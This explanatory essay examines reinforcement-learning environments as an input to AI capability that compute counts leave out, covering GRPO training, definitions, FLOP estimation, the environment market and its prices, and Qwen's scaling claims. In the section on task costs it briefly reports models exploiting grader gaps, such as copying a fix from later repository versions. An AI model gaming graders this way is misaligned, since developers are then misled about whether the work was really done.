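# The number and variety of reinforcement-learning environments as an uncounted input to AI capability

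## What a training environment is and what a compute count includes

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Post-training then shapes how it acts. Since OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, a growing part of post-training has been reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training procedure changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts happen inside an environment, a software setting such as a code repository, a copy of a shopping website or a mock spreadsheet. The usual measure of the amount of training is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP),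 the elementary additions and multiplications the chips perform.

Suppose two developers start from the same pre-trained model and spend the same FLOP on RL, each running a million rollouts (complete attempts at one task) of equal length. One developer spreads the rollouts evenly over ten environments, and the other over a thousand. The FLOP count is the same for both models, even though one trained on a hundred times as many pieces of software. The count also doesn't show whether the thousand environments differ in anything beyond names and colours, or whether the scoring rewarded good work or cheating. Researchers disagree about how far the two models would differ in ability, and the FLOP count is not enough to settle the question.

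What a compute count includes matters to anyone who wants AI development to move in small, testable scaling steps. A scaling step is the increase in capability from one model, or one stage of training, to the next. After a small step, the new model is still close to one that people have already examined, so most of what they learned about the earlier model's limits and safeguards carries over. A large step can give a model a dangerous ability between one round of tests and the next. Planning small steps requires a quantity that developers know before training and that tracks capability. Training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is attractive for this. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written by the research organisation Epoch AI with contributors from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, points out that developers roughly allocate compute before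 training begins, that others can audit it afterwards, and that it is comparable across organisations.

The same article shows that equal amounts of FLOP need not produce equal gains in ability, and that a relatively small amount can produce a large gain. Between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-high, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, while the added reasoning training probably used less than 10% of the compute of GPT-4o's pre-training. (That o1-high was built from GPT-4o is Epoch AI's best guess, and o1-high also uses more computation on each answer.) DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition during RL that used about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training. These gains came from a change in the kind of training, and they aren't evidence about the number of environments.

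The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), written on behalf of the large AI companies, describes how some developers decide in advance when they will test a model and how the results will affect further development. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests that companies share the expected compute in FLOP, a description of the pre-training data and the expected capability level before a run starts. If reinforcement-learning environments affect capability, a forecast of that level based only on compute will be wrong.

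### One training cycle

Fixing a software bug is a standard RL task. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for Epoch AI's newsletter, report that the task usually specifies a code repository at a particular point in its history, with some tests failing, and the environment provides the operating system and the tools for working on it.

1. The model receives a prompt that describes the bug and asks for a fix.
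2. It produces, say, 64 rollouts. In each it reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes or reaches a limit. The model picks its words partly at random, so the 64 attempts differ.
3. The grader, here a test suite, scores each result. Tests that failed before must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass. An attempt that meets both conditions earns 1, any other earns 0.
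4. The training procedure compares the attempts with one another. A common algorithm for this is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, credit to their colleague Junxiao Song. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation:

   advantage of attempt *i* = (score *i* − mean score) / standard deviation

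If 16 of the 64 attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The procedure then adjusts the weights to make the steps in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the steps in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from the version that made the attempts. Then the next batch of tasks begins.

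Learning comes from comparing attempts, so a task that every attempt fails or every attempt passes produces no learning. Each score equals the mean, each advantage is zero, and the 64 rollouts use compute without changing the model. With pass-or-fail scoring, the variance within a group is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the pass rate. This variance is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, about 0.02 at 2%, and zero at 0% or 100%.

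Practitioners have turned this into rules of thumb. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One in 128 is only 0.8%, so these thresholds differ, and the right floor depends on how many attempts the developer can run. A task with a true pass rate of 2% will produce no successes in 27% of groups of 64 rollouts and in 85% of groups of eight. A floor also helps catch broken tasks, whatever the training algorithm. If no attempt ever passes, the task may be broken, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer.

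At the upper end, a developer might drop a task once the model's pass rate reaches around 70%, a figure that appears to come from a single interviewee. GRPO's arithmetic does not explain this threshold, since the variance at 70% is 0.21, still close to the maximum. The reason given is that the developer can move on to harder tasks, where the model has more left to learn. The same person favoured a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because tasks beyond the model at the start come within reach later.

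The usefulness of a task depends on the model that attempts it. A thousand tasks that suit this year's model may be too easy to be of much use in training its successor, and they may have been too hard to be of much use in training its predecessor. Any count of tasks or environments needs that qualification, as well as an agreed definition of what to count.

### Environments and tasks

Barber and Denain define an environment by the actions open to the model (running code, clicking buttons, searching documents) and the context that determines what those actions do, such as the files or the state of a simulated application. A task is a prompt plus a grader. For example, a working copy of Excel is an environment, and "Make a pivot table of revenue by region from this data", together with a reference solution to check against, is a task within it. The same copy of Excel might support hundreds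 more tasks. In coding, each environment commonly holds only one task, because setting up another repository takes little work.

The boundary between an environment and a task is unclear partly because RL theory and industry use the words differently. In older RL theory, the environment includes the reward and the range of possible starting states, and a task is one particular starting state. In industry, some people call a single software container with one task an environment, while others use the word for a collection of containers with many tasks. Barber and Denain also place the grader in the task, whereas Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSched*, place it in the environment. A supplier's "thousand environments" could therefore mean a thousand different applications, or a thousand bugs that the model tackles through the same command line.

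Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, offer a way to sort this out. They treat an environment as a set of executable rules: what states the world can be in, what actions the agent has, how the world changes in response, what the agent observes, and what signals (test results, error messages, scores) come back. A task is a goal within those rules, with its constraints, its starting conditions and a check for success. That leaves three quantities a developer can increase:

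- **Rollouts.** The rules and the tasks stay as they are, and the developer collects more or better attempts, for instance by running the same coding tasks again and keeping the attempts that pass the unit tests.
- **Tasks.** The rules stay fixed while the goals multiply. A system called TaskCraft, for example, generates tasks of adjustable depth and breadth that all use the same interface.
- **Environments.** The rules themselves change. EnvScaler, for example, writes programs that create new settings with different tools and different constraints on using them.

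Zhang and colleagues classify borderline cases by what a method mainly delivers. A method scales environments if it delivers a reusable setting with changed rules, in which a model can make repeated attempts. It scales tasks if it has only checked that the buttons and paths needed for particular tasks work, so they classify Infinite Web, a generator of web tasks, as task scaling. The agent must also be able to detect the change. Two settings count as the same if no way of probing them produces a different sequence of observations, actions and signals, even when the underlying code is different.

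This test is stricter than ordinary usage. Under it, a thousand repositories with one bug each, all worked on with the same tools, look more like a thousand tasks than a thousand environments, though a repository with its own build system might qualify as a separate environment. The people who proposed the test also have a thesis to defend, since their paper argues that broad ability requires more environments in exactly this sense. Still, the test separates tasks from environments, which a headline number combines.

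Other recent papers use the same phrase differently. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) counts "Environment Scaling" as a way to improve a model, alongside making the model larger or letting it compute longer on each task. Its definition covers new objectives as well as new rules, so it includes much of what Zhang and colleagues call task scaling. In *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), the phrase means rebuilding the setting around a task while keeping the task's requirements the same; six models completed fewer tasks on three benchmarks after the rebuild. A reader who sees the phrase in a technical report therefore has to check what the developer increased. *WebAnything* (2026), which builds practice websites for agents, makes this easier by counting generated tasks, accepted tasks, collected rollouts and exported training examples separately.

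### What goes into a FLOP estimate

Epoch AI's database of AI models is a common source for training compute, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out the two methods behind it. One counts operations from the size of the network and the amount of data. For an ordinary language model the rule is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes over the data,

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Two of the six operations go into processing each token and four into working out the change to the weights. The other method multiplies the time the chips ran by their peak speed and by utilisation, the fraction of peak speed they reached in practice. OpenAI's image model iGPT-L took 2,500 chip-days on chips capable of 125 trillion operations a second, and at an assumed utilisation of 30% that makes 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute accepts both methods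 and calls the first more precise.

For RL the first method needs the number of rollouts. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* works through a case, the RL phase that produced R1-Zero:

8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 attempts × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion active parameters × 8 FLOP ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

The factor of 8 covers generating the attempts and updating the weights. Pre-training the same model took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek did not state the figures 1,024 and 64 for this run. Epoch AI took them from the company's earlier work and calls them the largest source of uncertainty.

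The formula includes the number of questions in each step, but not the number of different questions or the number of environments. Eight thousand steps of 1,024 questions make about 8.2 million draws, and the formula gives the same total whether those draws were 8.2 million separate problems or one set of 1,024 problems repeated 8,000 times.

| Input | In the usual estimate? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
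| Pre-training | Yes | Parameters × tokens |
| Generating rollouts, updating weights | Yes, if the estimate covers post-training | Attempts × length × parameters |
| Training and running models that score attempts | Usually not | Epoch AI finds it missing from existing compute rules |
| Having a model write environments and tasks | Usually not | Epoch AI leaves synthetic data out of its own sums |
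| Discarded versions of the model | No | The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving them out |
| Running the simulated software on ordinary processors | No | Neither method has a term for it |
| Human work on tasks and graders | No | It is not computation |
| Number, variety and quality of tasks and environments | No | Neither method has a term for it |

A compute estimate may not cover post-training. *Estimation* records fine-tuning in a separate column, while *Three issues* describes Epoch AI's figure as the sum of pre-training and post-training. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* adds that "reasoning training" has no precise definition, so it is not always clear which stages a published figure includes. The chip-time method also needs a separate utilisation rate for RL. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority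 of R&D compute spending*, assume a lower rate for RL than for pre-training because generating attempts uses the chips less fully. Applying the pre-training rate to RL chip-time would overstate its FLOP, perhaps severalfold.

Counting only the final training run can leave out most of a developer's research and development compute. Denain and Wu find that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on this compute in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. What the count includes can reverse a comparison. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* compares only final runs, and acknowledges that GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded versions on the grounds that their information does not explicitly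 enter the final model. That reasoning is weak for environments, because a developer may run an earlier model on candidate tasks to find their pass rates and keep only the suitable ones, in which case the results of those rollouts affect the final model through the choice of tasks.

A compute count could fix part of this by also including experiments, scoring models and the computation used to generate environments. *Three issues* notes that Moonshot AI had models generate whole training environments for Kimi K2. The developer with ten environments and the developer with a thousand might then have different totals, if the thousand took more computation to make. But if people wrote them, at hundreds of dollars or more per task, the broader count would still miss them. Even a complete count wouldn't show whether the thousand environments resemble one another.

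Yang and colleagues come close to testing this directly by holding the number of rollouts fixed and changing only which tasks the model practises on. They trained Qwen3 models, an open family from Alibaba, on a pool of 2,550 tasks in 51 environments built with EnvScaler. Every step used 64 tasks with eight rollouts each. One arm selected tasks at random. In the other, a scheduler gave half of each batch to environments and tasks the model had seen little of, and half to tasks where the model's scores were predicted to vary between attempts. After 200 steps, the four-billion-parameter model scored 31.9 with the scheduler and 28.8 with random selection on BFCL-v3, a test of using software tools over several turns. The scheduler added about 35 seconds to a 25-minute training step.

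Neither half of the method helped much alone. Choosing only for coverage of environments scored 29.7 on the same test, and choosing only for differing outcomes scored 29.2. The gains are modest, and the largest model had 30 billion parameters. Equal numbers of rollouts ensure only roughly equal FLOP, because rollouts vary in length. Both arms also drew on the same 51 environments, so the experiment tests how a developer uses a pool and does not show what a larger pool would add.

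## Who builds environments and what they cost

A program wrote the 51 environments that Yang and colleagues used, but large AI companies still depend much more on people to build theirs. Kourabi and Patel (2026) explain in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the text for pre-training was already on the internet, while developers have to construct most RL tasks from scratch. A market has formed around that work, and buyers and sellers keep most prices and contracts private.

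The fullest public account of the market comes from Barber and Denain. In early 2026 they interviewed nine people on calls and nine more in writing. Another four people only checked the findings. The interviewees worked at environment start-ups, frontier laboratories (the companies that train the most capable models) and "neolabs", younger developers such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The article identifies them only by role and does not give the number from each group. Founders who sell environments benefit if the market sounds large, so a price is more reliable when a buyer confirms it. Kourabi and Patel, of the industry-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, give more detail on which laboratory buys from whom, but they present many of their figures as their own estimates.

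### From mathematics problems to office software

Mathematics and coding came first because a program can check the answers. A mathematics task usually needs only a problem and a correct result, with no software around it. One neolab researcher told Barber and Denain that these two fields still have the most tasks. However, one interviewee thought demand for mathematics may be falling, and a founder said mathematics tasks are easy to make but do less for a model's other abilities.

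Coding tasks have meanwhile become more elaborate. Besides the repository and its tests, newer ones include tools that engineers use every day, such as GitHub, a code editor and the issue tracker Linear. Kourabi and Patel describe environments that combine a coding tool with a copy of the messaging program Slack, so that the model can receive a request for a different feature halfway through its work. Grading also gets harder, because many solutions may pass the unit tests while some are much better designed than others.

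Suppliers later began selling copies of websites. They hire developers, often overseas, to reproduce the pages of a site such as DoorDash, and the buyer trains a model to navigate them. The model can then place thousands of practice orders without sending any to a real restaurant. Copies also let buyers train models when a site's owner doesn't want AI agents on it. Amazon, for example, has blocked most such agents and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool.

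Barber and Denain found that office software is the main area of growth alongside coding. Typical tasks are filing an expense report, updating a customer's record or making slides from a brief. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were teaching models to use Salesforce's customer database, Zendesk's customer-support software and Cerner's health-records applications. One founder, who sells environments, expected this kind of work to "explode" in 2026 because laboratories look for work that is both valuable and easy to measure.

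The finance tasks of Halluminate, a San Francisco start-up, show how far the work has moved from mathematics problems. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, describes one in which the model must prepare changes to a contract using 160 files, 21 emails in nine threads and the minutes of four meetings. The terms of the deal change along the way, so the model has to find the latest instructions and leave the rest of the contract unchanged. The task is one of 88 in a test that Halluminate published in August 2026. The best of seven leading models averaged 51% on the test. Low scores help Halluminate's sales, because it builds environments to correct the weaknesses it finds.

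### Four kinds of builder

Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 specialist start-ups, nearly all of them at the earliest stage of funding, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Some copy websites, while others, such as Mechanize, concentrate on software engineering. HUD sells tools that wrap an existing program, such as a game or a spreadsheet, so that a model can operate it and many copies can run at once.

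A few of these firms have grown very quickly, according to the firms themselves or their backers. Fleet builds copies of applications such as Salesforce and Excel. In April 2026 The Information, citing one unnamed person with knowledge of the talks, reported that Fleet was negotiating to raise at least $50 million at a valuation of about $750 million, and that its annualised revenue had grown from $1 million to more than $60 million within months. Halluminate, which has nine employees, raised $30 million. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, says that its annualised revenue is above $50 million and that four of the five large American developers of closed models are paying customers.

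Both companies annualise by multiplying one quarter's revenue by four, so Fleet's $60 million is about $15 million in a single quarter, and Halluminate's $50 million is about $12.5 million. A few large orders can produce such a quarter, and the next one may not match it. Kourabi and Patel note that laboratories buy a website copy once and reuse it for later models, which makes multiplying by four riskier here than for a company that sells subscriptions.

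The data-labelling firms Surge, Mercor, Handshake and Turing built their businesses on supplying people to write and judge training data, and they now sell environments too. Their advantage is staff; as one founder told Barber and Denain, "they have the guys." A laboratory that suddenly needs many tasks can get them from such a firm faster than it could hire people itself. Part of the price pays for supervision and quality checks.

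Scale AI used to be one of the largest of these suppliers, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024, according to Kourabi and Patel. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of it for $14.3 billion. Several laboratories then largely stopped using Scale and moved their business to its rivals, because they did not want Meta to learn what data they were requesting. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million in September, and suggested that Scale's former customers may account for part of the rise. Scale said in February 2026 that nearly half of its new training-data projects involve RL environments, according to Inc. Russia.

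Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025, according to financial documents seen by The Information. That implies 2025 revenue of about $360 million, well below the annualised figure from that September. About 91% of the 2026 revenue came from developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The total covers all of Mercor's data work, and a large part of it goes to the experts who do the work, so it is only an upper limit on what the company earned from environments. Mercor also agreed to acquire Deeptune, a maker of simulated workplaces, four months after Deeptune had raised $43 million.

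Some AI laboratories build environments themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently, and the two point to job advertisements from Anthropic and xAI. A laboratory that builds its own environments avoids paying a supplier's margin and keeps its training priorities secret. In some fields, above all AI research, its own staff are the experts. Cursor can also turn its users' activity into training tasks. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI is building up its own human-data team to rely less on Surge, Mercor and Handshake.

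Laboratories buy the rest in different ways. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer. Having many suppliers pushes prices down and attracts investors, whose money covers part of the suppliers' costs. Kourabi and Patel also believe that Anthropic makes most of its suppliers build to its own technical format so that they are easier to manage. They think OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams do much of the buying.

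**Software companies.** The maker of a program knows its unusual cases better than others who copy it. Anthropic has a partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI has partnerships with Shopify and Stripe for shopping. The terms are not public, but Barber and Denain think the software companies probably at least help make environments or tasks. Google owns both a leading AI laboratory and widely used programs such as Docs and Sheets, so it doesn't need to copy those programs. It has also tightened its limits on automated access to Gmail, which makes Gmail harder for others to copy.

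Nearly all of these environments stay private. Kourabi and Patel report that most start-ups sell under exclusive contracts. The main exception they name is Prime Intellect, which publishes its environments and runs a shared collection, the Environments Hub. The company has offered bounties for additions, including versions of well-known benchmarks, tasks drawn from textbooks and a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Mayfield, a venture-capital firm that has invested in the environment start-up Bespoke Labs, reports that Prime Intellect raised $130 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Prime Intellect's reasons for sharing are partly commercial, because a large free collection attracts customers for the computing power and training tools the company also sells.

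Laboratories also use environments for purposes other than RL, so even a full list of a laboratory's purchases would include environments it didn't use for RL. RL is the main use, and an employee of one start-up estimated that requests for it outnumber requests for benchmarks by ten or twenty to one. But a laboratory can also collect successful rollouts from an environment and train a model to imitate them, a method called supervised fine-tuning, which needs only one good example of a task. One founder said that laboratories behind the leaders tend to prefer this method because large-scale RL is hard to set up. Suppliers often don't know how laboratories use their environments.

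### What a task and an environment cost

The published prices come from a small number of people.

| Item | Reported price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000; rarely $20,000, for complex software engineering | Several interviewees of Barber and Denain, including a seller and a neolab researcher |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee of Barber and Denain |
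| Exclusive use | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price | Two founders, independently |
| Contract with a supplier | Often six to seven figures a quarter | A founder; a neolab researcher had seen $300,000–500,000 |

Expert labour accounts for much of the price of a task. Labelbox, which supplies specialists to OpenAI among others, says that about a fifth of its contractors earn more than $90 an hour, according to ForkLog, a news site. At $90 an hour, $200 pays for a little over two hours of work and $2,000 for about 22, not counting the time spent checking the result. Checking takes time because models exploit gaps in the grader. In a badly prepared coding task, a model can look up later versions of the repository and copy the fix. One founder said that closing such gaps takes many rounds of revision. Labelbox, which sells the experts' time, also expected rates for the best of them to reach $150–250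 an hour within eighteen months.

The fifteenfold difference between the two kinds of copy comes largely from how closely they match the original. A laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many suppliers have an AI model write a buggy imitation of a website, which is useless for training. Suppliers defend high prices partly by arguing that a poor task wastes the compute a laboratory spends on it.

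Tasks can cost more than the environment that holds them. If a laboratory buys a website copy for $20,000 and orders 300 tasks for it at $1,000 each, the tasks cost $300,000, fifteen times the price of the copy. The copy can be reused for later models, but many of the tasks become too easy and need replacing. Wu, who has a commercial interest in the claim, says that the complexity of Halluminate's environments has to double every six to eight months to keep improving the leading models.

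Barber and Denain do not specify whether the range of $200–2,000 refers to exclusive or shared tasks, so part of the spread may reflect the terms of sale rather than the quality of the work. A laboratory that pays $1 million for exclusive tasks gets between a fifth and a quarter as many as it would on shared terms. Exclusivity doesn't make the tasks any better for training its model, but it prevents competitors from training on them.

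Prices may also differ between countries. Kourabi and Patel think Surge sells to the Chinese laboratories Moonshot and Z.ai, and report that Chinese venture capitalists are trying to set up domestic suppliers that would charge less than Western ones.

### Spending on environments and spending on compute

Barber and Denain recount a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had internally discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. The report does not establish that Anthropic went on to spend the money. ForkLog, retelling the story a few weeks later, put the sum at "up to" $1 billion and called it a rumour.

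Barber and Denain compare the figure with the roughly $19 billion OpenAI is projected to spend on research and development compute in 2026. Spending on environments is about 5% of that. The two figures come from different companies, and Anthropic is the smaller one, but even allowing for this, Barber and Denain expect spending on compute to be much larger than spending on environments.

Comparing spending within OpenAI gives a higher share. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 on human experts and RL environments together, rising to $8 billion by 2030. The $19 billion for 2026 is roughly double the 2025 figure, so OpenAI's research compute cost about $9.5 billion in 2025. Experts and environments would have come to about a tenth of that. The share for environments alone must be smaller, because the experts also do other data work.

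Anthropic disclosed its compute spending in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 for a planned sale of shares. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the filing that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The article's breakdown has no separate line for data or environments. If Anthropic did spend $1 billion a year on environments, they would have cost $0.5 billion over those six months, equal to about 8% of that compute spending.

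The share would have been much larger when the discussion took place. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent at least $1.2 billion on the same category of compute, or $2.4 billion a year, so $1 billion for environments would have been around 40% of that. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its managers knew that the compute bill was about to rise steeply. Even so, they were considering spending a large fraction of the company's research compute bill at the time, which suggests that they expected a good deal from environments.

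None of these totals can be converted into a number of environments. At $200–2,000 each, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and five million tasks. For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, according to Kourabi and Patel. But according to ForkLog, Anthropic's $1 billion would also pay for running the simulated applications. Some of it might also buy exclusivity or expensive copies of a few complex programs, so two laboratories could each spend $1 billion and end up with collections that differ tenfold in size.

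## The view that environments drive capability in their own right

A laboratory would have good reason to spend $1 billion on environments if practice in many different settings made its models better at work they had never practised. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) made the case for this in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, an essay for Mechanize, a firm that sells environments. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs building them.

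### The analogy with GPT-3

Before GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, developers pre-trained a model on general text and then fine-tuned it separately for each task. GPT-3 could do many of those tasks from a few examples in its prompt, often better than the specialised models. Barnett and colleagues think RL is still at the pre-GPT-3 stage. Developers train on a small number of environments, and the resulting skills break down when conditions differ from those in training. They expect RL across thousands of varied environments to produce models that adapt quickly to new tasks.

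Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew a similar comparison in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. GPT-1 learned mostly from fiction, and getting better at predicting fiction did little to improve its predictions of other text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sweep of the web. It could roughly continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, though nobody had trained it to do so. Amodei thinks RL is following the same path, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He said Anthropic builds environments "because we want to generalize" and isn't trying to cover every skill.

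Anthropic buys environments, so unlike Mechanize it gains nothing from talking up demand for them, though it does gain if investors expect its models to keep improving. The GPT history it relies on doesn't show how much of the improvement came from broader text, because each model was also larger than the last and used more compute. Amodei himself lists compute, the quantity of data and the breadth of data as separate factors. He also reports that scores on many RL tasks rise by a similar amount each time the length of training is multiplied by the same factor. That pattern would fit equally well with the view that compute drives most of the improvement.

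Patel asked why companies teach models to use Slack if those models can already learn on the fly. His question has some force because faithful copies of products such as Slack are expensive, which suggests that laboratories want skill with particular products as well as breadth.

### How much practice a large run would need

Barnett and colleagues also estimate how much material RL would need to match the compute of pre-training. They work in task-time, the time a person would take to do the training tasks, counting each task once. They start from DeepSeek-R1, which they believe trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems at five minutes each:

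600,000 problems × 5 minutes = 3 million minutes ≈ 5.7 years

6 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 3 million minutes = 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per minute of task-time

6 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per minute = 3 billion minutes ≈ 5,700 years

The target of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP represents the pre-training compute of a leading model in mid-2025. The essay rounds the answer to 6,000 years and treats 10,000 as the right order of magnitude. It estimates that the video game GTA V or Windows Server 2008 took about 10,000 years of human effort, and that writing GPT-3's 300 billion tokens of training text took tens of thousands. The training figures count years of round-the-clock work, so 5,700 of them equal about 25,000 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year.

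The estimate assumes that the number of attempts at each problem, the number of passes through the problem set, and the FLOP that each attempt uses per minute of human work all stay the same. Epoch AI's reconstruction of the run, with 64 attempts at each of 8.2 million draws, implies about 14 passes through 600,000 problems. Changing one assumption at a time changes the estimate substantially.

| Assumption changed | Task-time needed for 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
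|---|---|
| None | 5,700 years |
| Rollouts ten times longer per human minute | 570 years |
| 16 attempts per problem instead of 64 | 23,000 years |
| One pass through the problems instead of 14 | 78,000 years |
| 63,000 problems behind DeepSeek's run instead of 600,000 | 600 years |

Rollouts could easily become longer. DeepSeek's model wrote about 4,000 tokens for a problem that takes a person five minutes, or 800 per human minute. An agent that reads files, runs tests and starts again after a mistake might produce 8,000 per human minute. Each minute of task-time would then use ten times as much compute, and a developer would use up the same budget with a tenth as much task-time.

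The last row corrects what looks like a mistake in the starting figure of 600,000. In Guo and colleagues' paper, that is roughly the number of worked solutions collected for supervised fine-tuning, and one problem could have several. They list about 26,000 mathematics problems, 22,000 science and engineering questions and 15,000 logic puzzles in DeepSeek-R1's RL data, along with coding problems and 66,000 general questions. The 63,000 problems in the first three groups amount to about seven months of task-time. Coding problems would add to that, but six years is probably much too high.

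If nothing else changes, a thousandfold increase in compute still requires a thousandfold increase in task-time, so the essay is right that developers would need far more material or far more repetition. But the calculation concerns only the amount of practice. A developer could supply all 5,700 years of task-time with mathematics problems without testing the claim that variety produces general skill.

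### Replication training

People could hardly write that much material by hand at present prices. If each task took a person eight hours, 5,700 years would amount to more than six million tasks, which would cost between $1.25 billion and $12.5 billion at $200–2,000 each.

Barnett and colleagues propose replication training as a cheaper source of environments. The model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and writes its own version, and the grader checks whether the two behave identically. A command-line tool that encrypts files would be an early target, because the grader can run both on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Websites, professional software and games could follow. The internet already holds a vast amount of software, just as it held the text for pre-training. Long replication tasks also reward a model for following instructions exactly, noticing its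 own errors and continuing until the whole program works.

The essay concedes that thorough tests take a lot of engineering, that programmers seldom need an exact copy of existing software, and that replication probably would not teach management or planning outside software. Its forecast of general skill also depends on thousands of diverse environments, but by the definitions of Zhang and colleagues, a thousand command-line tools built through the same terminal are mostly task scaling.

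### What Alibaba reports about its Qwen models

Alibaba's Qwen team has made the most direct claim by a developer. In Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, which announced the new model in February 2026, the team wrote that the gains from post-training over the Qwen3 series "primarily stem from" scaling up virtually every RL task and environment it could think of. The team said it focused on making environments harder and more general rather than on particular tests.

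The announcement includes a chart that plots average rank against the scaling of RL environments. A model's average rank is the mean of its rankings among other models on five tests of agent skills (BFCL-V4, VITA-Bench, DeepPlanning, Tool-Decathlon and MCP-Mark), so the best possible value is 1.

In Alibaba's published comparison of six models, for example, Qwen3.5 comes second or third on all five tests. Its average rank is 2.6, behind Claude Opus 4.5 at 2.2 but ahead of GPT-5.2 at 3.0 and the earlier Qwen3-Max-Thinking at 5.0. Because Qwen3.5 does well on every test, one unusually good result can't explain its position.

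Average rank does not show how large an improvement is. Between Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Qwen3.5, Qwen's score rose by 19.5 points on Tool-Decathlon and by 5.2 on BFCL-V4, and each rise moved it up three places. Small margins can affect rank as much as large ones. Qwen3.5 leads Gemini 3 Pro by 0.4 points on BFCL-V4 and Claude by 0.4 on DeepPlanning; if both results had gone the other way, its average rank would have been 3.0, level with GPT-5.2. Average rank also depends on which rivals Alibaba includes, and it can't improve beyond first place. A chart of average rank therefore cannot be used to estimate how much capability another thousand environments would add.

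The cause of the improvement is even harder to establish. Alibaba does not state that it held compute fixed as it added environments. The Decoder's report on the Qwen3.5 release describes a "massively expanded" RL phase, which suggests that the amount of RL rose along with its variety. Alibaba also reports new software that made RL three to five times faster. Pre-training changed too. Before any post-training, the Qwen3.5 base model scored 43.3 on a software-engineering test, compared with 31.8 for the Qwen3-235B base model. Alibaba's phrase "tasks and environments" also combines two quantities that could have different effects.

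Alibaba repeated the claim in May 2026, in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7*, with a chart covering eight tests. The horizontal axis is the number of training environments, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours*, which notes that Alibaba reported all the results itself. This version of the claim is stronger because Alibaba says that none of the test environments, or anything from their domains, appeared in training, and because it found that gains on any subset of the tests reliably predicted gains on the others. Alibaba takes this second result as a sign of general ability, but a large increase in RL compute could produce the same pattern if it improved the model generally.

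The number on that horizontal axis also needs careful interpretation, because Alibaba builds each training instance from a task, a harness (the program that connects the model to its tools) and a grader, and recombines the three freely. A thousand tasks, five harnesses and two graders would give 10,000 combinations. Practising one task through several harnesses may well teach a model to cope with unfamiliar interfaces, but those combinations would be less varied than 10,000 unrelated programs.

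Both announcements promised a technical report with more detail on the scaling, but none seems to have appeared for the main model. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in April, covers another model in the family. In November 2026, *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) still cited the announcement for Qwen3.5, although it cited full technical reports for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

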